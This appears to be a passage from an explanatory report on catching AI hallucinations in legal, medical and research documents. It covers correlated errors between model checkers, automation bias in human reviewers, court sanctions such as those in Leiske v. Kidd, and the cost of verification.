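Software can also detect doubt by comparing several answers to the same question, as the two-answer fix in the SimpleQA experiment did. In *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, Hintsanen (2026) built a filter that compares three answers, rephrases the question, and measures how much of the answer's wording comes from the source. It blocked no answers to the answerable questions. But when two sources conflicted, it let GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini answer seven out of ten questions that they should have declined, because their answers kept following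 the same source. If the blood-pressure trial's file contained both the old protocol with eight visits and the new one with ten, this filter could pass "eight" with high confidence. A plain instruction to abstain blocked answers to all ten conflict questions, but also to one of the ten answerable ones. With so few questions of each kind, these rates are rough.

### How the misses add up

A good checker can still let errors into a finished document. Suppose that a draft has five unsupported claims and a checker catches each with a probability of 90%. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

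1 − 0.9^5 = 41%.

False alarms are also a problem, especially when errors are rare. If ten claims in 1,000 are wrong, and the checker catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the correct claims, someone will have to read nine correct warnings and about 50 false ones. Precision looks better in the tests described above because their creators planted many errors.

A second checker helps less if it tends to miss the same claims as the first. If it also catches 90%, and its misses are independent of the first one's, only 1% of unsupported claims escape both, and the chance that at least one of the five gets through falls to 5%. If it catches only half of what the first one missed, that chance is 23%.

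A checker is more likely to miss errors when it resembles the model that wrote the text. Two models trained on much the same text will share many misconceptions. If one writes "leaving the scene of an accident" from memory, a checker with the same knowledge is likely to accept the phrase. Both may also misread the same ambiguous sentence in a protocol. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated between models from the same developer or with the same basic design, and also between more accurate models. This last result suggests that the best available checkers may increasingly fail on the same claims as the best writing models.

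Checking the text with another company's model may not be enough to catch the errors. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Qwen model and a Google Gemma model misjudged the same 124 claims and gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors made by one grading model of a different kind.

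Other results are more encouraging. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, three leading models used as judges shared only 16% to 21% of their errors on average. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), the problems found by two reviews overlapped by 52.2% when the same model did both, and by 37% to 46% when different models did them. A different model therefore finds some problems that repeating the same check would miss, although the advantage is modest.

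In the PARCEL results, three or more of the seven models were wrong on 290 of the 3,396 claims. If the models had made errors independently, that number would have been about 51. The difference is partly because some claims are harder than others for every model. *When Citations Mislead?* recommends combining models, for example by majority vote, because all seven were wrong on only eight claims. But at least four were wrong on 158 claims, so a majority would have been right only about 95% of the time, compared with 97% for Gemini 3 Flash alone.

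Combining checks that work in different ways would probably help more. A database lookup, a text search for quoted words and a program that adds up the weeks of a trial all make mistakes, but they don't share a language model's misconceptions. They can't determine whether a case supports an argument or whether a risk is reasonably foreseeable. Every automated check described here still depends on a model for those questions.

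## Do human reviewers catch what is left?

Human reviewers remove many of the errors that get past software, but they approve some, especially when the text reads well, cites sources and is usually right. Their approval matters because the law holds people responsible for these documents, even when a model wrote them.

### Who answers for the text

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, advises US lawyers that relying on a model's output without appropriate independent verification could breach their duty of competence. How much checking is appropriate depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who has tested a tool on a sample of contracts may not have to reread every contract it summarises. Before filing anything in court, however, lawyers must review the model's analysis and citations and correct any errors, including omissions such as a failure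 to cite controlling authority. The opinion is only guidance, and each state sets its own binding rules.

Anyone who signs a court filing in Florida represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited", under the Supreme Court of Florida's *In re Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (2026). The rule took effect on 15 June and also applies to people without lawyers. Penalties can include a reprimand, paying the other side's legal fees and dismissal of the case. The rule replaced differing local orders that required people to disclose their use of AI, and Florida's courts may no longer impose such requirements.

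Signers in Florida already had to represent that there were good grounds for the document, but only to the best of their "knowledge, information, and belief". The new clause on authorities lacks that qualification. On a plain reading, a signer who honestly believed an invented case was real would still have made a false representation, although the court could decide not to penalize them.

Research ethics imposes comparable duties. In US drug trials, investigators are responsible for obtaining volunteers' consent, and an ethics board must require that the information given to volunteers meets the consent regulations. These rules make no exception for text written by software. But a second review doesn't guarantee that omissions are caught. Ethics boards approved consent forms for the SUPPORT trial that the regulator later found had omitted risks.

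Courts generally don't let lawyers pass this duty on to someone else. In January 2026, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania (2026) found that two lawyers had violated their obligations over a memorandum with AI errors. One, a senior lawyer in New York, hadn't read the cases it cited. The other, her local co-counsel, signed and filed it at her request without reading them either. The senior lawyer had responded to the errors by firing a new lawyer in her office who had used AI. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports a similar case in Delaware, where a judge found that three lawyers had committed violations but fined only two. The third had received the brief at the last minute but still took responsibility for its errors.

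### How well professionals resist wrong advice

There is little direct evidence on how well lawyers catch these errors. The ideal experiment would plant errors in model-written briefs and count how many the lawyers found, but most evidence comes from interviews and studies with other aims. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), public defenders said that misleading summaries and interpretations were harder to detect than obvious citation errors. One gave the example of asking a legal research tool whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity. The tool might answer that the state's courts are split and cite a real case, but the case wouldn't support that answer.

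Good writing can make such errors harder to notice. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested models on the exam for members of Poland's National Board of Appeal, which included writing a judgment. No model wrote a judgment that was consistent, logically sound and based on the right legal provisions. But the style was so professional that the judgments looked legally valid at first glance, even to the examining committee. The committee found the faults because examiners have to read closely, but a busy lawyer might miss them.

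Researchers have measured this problem more precisely in medicine. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians gave 736 answers to clinical questions, both unaided and with a model's advice. The advice raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%, a net gain of about 87 correct answers. But when a physician's unaided answer was right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer only 64.6% of the time. There were few such cases, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 78%.

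Citations greatly changed how the physicians responded:

| | Advice without a citation | Advice with a citation |
|---|---|---|
| Physician was wrong and adopted correct advice | 34% | 77% |
| Physician was right and resisted wrong advice | 92% | 35% |

The physicians seem to have treated citations more as a reason to trust the advice than as a way to check it. Part of the difference may instead arise because questions that attract citations differ from those that don't. If the citations themselves did cause the difference, they will help physicians when the model is right in more than about 57% of the cases where the two disagree and one of them is correct.

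A good model passes that test easily, so reviewers are usually right to defer to it. When the text is nearly always correct, a reviewer who trusts the model will make fewer mistakes overall than one who trusts only their own judgment, but will also miss the errors they are there to catch.

Explanations can have the same effect as citations. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't eliminate the harm. In another study it cites, explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis even though the explanations contained errors. In randomised trials from 2025 and 2026, doctors working with AI did not always do better than the AI alone.

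The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions, some of them wrong. People were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they had a favourable view of AI. The report describes this as an example of automation bias, and notes that the strength of this bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

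These experiments all differ somewhat from proofreading. A physician choosing a diagnosis makes one decision, whereas someone reviewing a consent form has to make dozens and notice what is missing. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a review of research on automation, distinguishes following bad advice from missing a problem that the software didn't flag. The second mistake is probably more common in regulated documents, where many errors are omissions. *For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical notes, points out that omissions may be particularly hard to spot because the reader has to recognise an absence.

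Review is still worth doing. *For the record* cites a study of notes produced by speech recognition, in which human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Reviewers may catch fewer of a language model's mistakes, because these usually don't leave the odd sentences that misheard words often do.

### A correction that kept the false law

*Leiske v. Kidd*, a 2026 Delaware case about the advance payment of legal fees, shows how a reviewer can correct the appearance of an error without correcting the error itself. On 22 January, the plaintiffs filed a brief signed by Richard Rollo of the Wilmington law firm Richards, Layton & Finger. Five days later, the defendants told the court that the brief contained fictitious citations, invented quotations and false statements of law.

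Rollo's side responded the next day. They admitted that they had used generative AI to revise the text and hadn't verified the citations, and they blamed an oversight in a paralegal's review. They also filed a corrected brief, which removed the quotation marks from the invented quotations but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. In a further letter, they insisted that the authorities were real and supported their arguments, and accused the defendants of seeking a "litigation advantage".

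The judge, Vice Chancellor Lori Will, gave an example in her order of 1 July (Will, *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, 2026). The corrected brief still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.* to support the claim that fiduciaries, who manage something on others' behalf, almost always have financial interests aligned with the organisations they serve. *Perconti* is a real case, but it concerns the use of company funds for personal benefit and doesn't contain that claim. Will wrote that a lawyer cannot meet the duty to check by relying on a paralegal, "much less on an artificial intelligence program". She ordered Rollo and the firm to explain why she shouldn't penalise them, and asked whether Rollo had personally read the opinions before filing the correction.

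Rollo was an unlikely person to make this mistake. Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, reports that he chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a pilot of Perplexity Enterprise, the tool he used for the brief. He assigned the citation checking to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, then filed the brief without verifying the authorities himself. In November, the court ordered him to pay $2,500 personally. It didn't order more training because he had already taken several courses on AI ethics and led the firm's training.

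Removing the quotation marks made the errors harder to detect. Searching the opinions for the quoted words could have exposed the errors in the original brief, because the words weren't there. The corrected brief had no quotations to search for, and a citation lookup would have confirmed that *Perconti* exists, so somebody had to read the case to find the error.

The opposing side did that reading, as it had in a patent case before the US District Court for the District of Kansas. In that case, Overstock gave the court a table of the other side's fabricated and misleading citations. Opponents have a strong incentive to look for errors, but most consent forms, clinical notes and privacy assessments have no opponent reading them.

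### The cost of checking

Reviewing a draft properly can take as long as writing it. Suppose checking one claim in a consent form against the protocol takes three minutes, mostly spent finding the right page. A form with 40 claims would then take two hours to check. If an experienced coordinator could write the form in that time, using the model would save no time.

Studies in medicine suggest that reviewing AI drafts often takes up much of the time they save. *For the record* describes studies in which software drafted a note on a 15-minute consultation in about a minute, but clinicians in simulations took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. At that rate, a doctor who saw 20 patients a day would spend an hour and a half editing, though that could still be quicker than writing the notes from scratch. The results for replies to patients' messages are less encouraging. *A scoping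 review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in real-world pilots used few of the AI drafts and edited nearly all the ones they used. Many felt that the drafts reduced their burden, but measured time savings were inconsistent.

*The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) argues that checking is becoming the main use of lawyers' time in AI-assisted drafting, while clients resist paying by the hour for text that a machine wrote. Formal Opinion 512 allows lawyers who charge by the hour to bill for the time they spend reviewing a draft, but not for the time the software saved them. Checking by software also takes work. In tests by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5 took an average of 15.3 steps to check each short excerpt. The researchers also worry that litigants without subscriptions to commercial databases are at a disadvantage.

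The most obvious way to shorten review is to link each claim to the exact passage that supports it. If a link cut the time per claim from three minutes to 45 seconds, the consent form would take half an hour to check instead of two hours. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations reduce over-reliance when verifying the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone, and can increase it otherwise. A link to a 100-page protocol is therefore of little use, and may do harm by making the claim look verified. A link to the supporting sentence is much better, if the reviewer opens it.

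Reviewers can also start with the riskiest fields, such as doses, dates and risks. Checking ten such claims in the 40-claim form at three minutes each would take half an hour. If each of the other 30 claims had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, there would be a 26% chance of at least one error among them, though probably a less harmful one. This approach works best when errors are concentrated in a few places. For example, most of the false claims in the investment memos were wrong numbers, so a reviewer who checked only the figures would have covered most of the errors.

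Neither method finds omissions. Reviewers need a list of what the draft should contain, such as InformGen's risk table, to see what is missing. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) describes a similar approach for summaries of witness testimony, using a tool that points out both missing facts and unsupported claims.

Reviewers can also reach their own answer before they see the model's. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance. Doing this for a whole document would be too slow, because the reviewer would have to write most of it. But a doctor could note the diagnosis and treatment plan before opening the draft, and a lawyer could write down what a key case decided before reading the model's description of it.

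### Do sanctions and training work?

The case for sanctions is that they make checking worth its cost. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers now check AI-written briefs because a failure to check costs more than checking, thanks to court penalties, malpractice claims and damage to their reputations. In purely financial terms, checking pays if

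c < q × S,

where c is the cost of checking, q is the probability that an unchecked filing will lead to a penalty, and S is the total cost of that penalty. Suppose that checking a brief takes five hours at $400 an hour, and that 5% of unchecked briefs get their authors into trouble. The total cost of being caught would have to exceed $40,000. A fine of $2,500 is far below that, so most of the deterrent would have to come from lost clients, wasted work and embarrassment.

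The formula also suggests that if models make fewer errors, q falls and the same penalty deters less. Lawyers would then have less reason to check, even though the remaining errors would be harder to find.

Some penalties are much larger than Rollo's. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) describes a case in which a federal court in Oregon fined a lawyer $15,500, using a formula based on the number of fake citations and quotations. The court also struck the briefs and permanently dismissed the clients' claims, partly because the evidence suggested that a client had taken part.

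Yet incidents have continued, sometimes involving the same people. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, quotes a decision about a lawyer named Rajan whom the court had already fined $2,500. At the hearing, Rajan asked for whatever penalty was fair "to stop me from this nonsense". The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) describes an earlier case in which a lawyer who knew her motion contained fabricated quotations filed further papers that repeated one of the quotations and attributed it to a different case. Brinsa describes a Justice Department investigation of a federal prosecutor who blamed invented quotations on mistakenly filing a draft and didn't disclose his use of AI. The investigators found he had intentionally violated his duty to be candid with the court.

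Liu and colleagues found that filings with fabricated citations became more common each year despite the sanctions, but AI use was also growing, and there might have been even more incidents without the sanctions. Recorded cases fell during 2026, but models were improving over the same period, so neither trend shows whether sanctions work. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) also points out that the record contains only those who were caught. A better test would compare similar courts with different penalties and count errors in a random sample of filings.

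There is a similar case for training. Before most firms had policies on AI, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *I Always Felt that Something Was Wrong*, interviewed 24 professionals in law, healthcare, information technology and academia about complying with rules when using language models. The professionals worried most about leaking sensitive information, and to prevent this many altered the facts they gave the model or left out details. Not all had been trained on these risks, and without specific guidelines they had to interpret their obligations for themselves.

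Those precautions may protect confidentiality but make the text less accurate. The model will write about the altered facts it receives, so the user has to change them all back afterwards and could make an error with each change. The researchers did too few interviews to show how common these habits were, and they didn't test whether the precautions worked.

By 2026, many organisations had the guidance that these workers lacked, but people didn't always follow it. In April, Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading US law firm, apologised to a bankruptcy judge for a filing with hallucinated citations. Mukunda (2026) reports in *Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI's Hype* that the firm said its lawyers hadn't followed its policies and training requirements, and that a second review had also failed.

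Rollo's firm had a policy too. Since July 2025, it had required an experienced lawyer to check that anything staff produced with AI was correct and complete, and over 200 staff had taken its course on AI ethics by January 2026. Brinsa reports that the court accepted these safeguards as a reason not to hold the firm jointly responsible. This decision is fair to a firm that tried to prevent the error, and it encourages others to do the same. But it also lets a firm avoid a penalty by training its staff and writing a good policy, even if nobody checks the cases cited.
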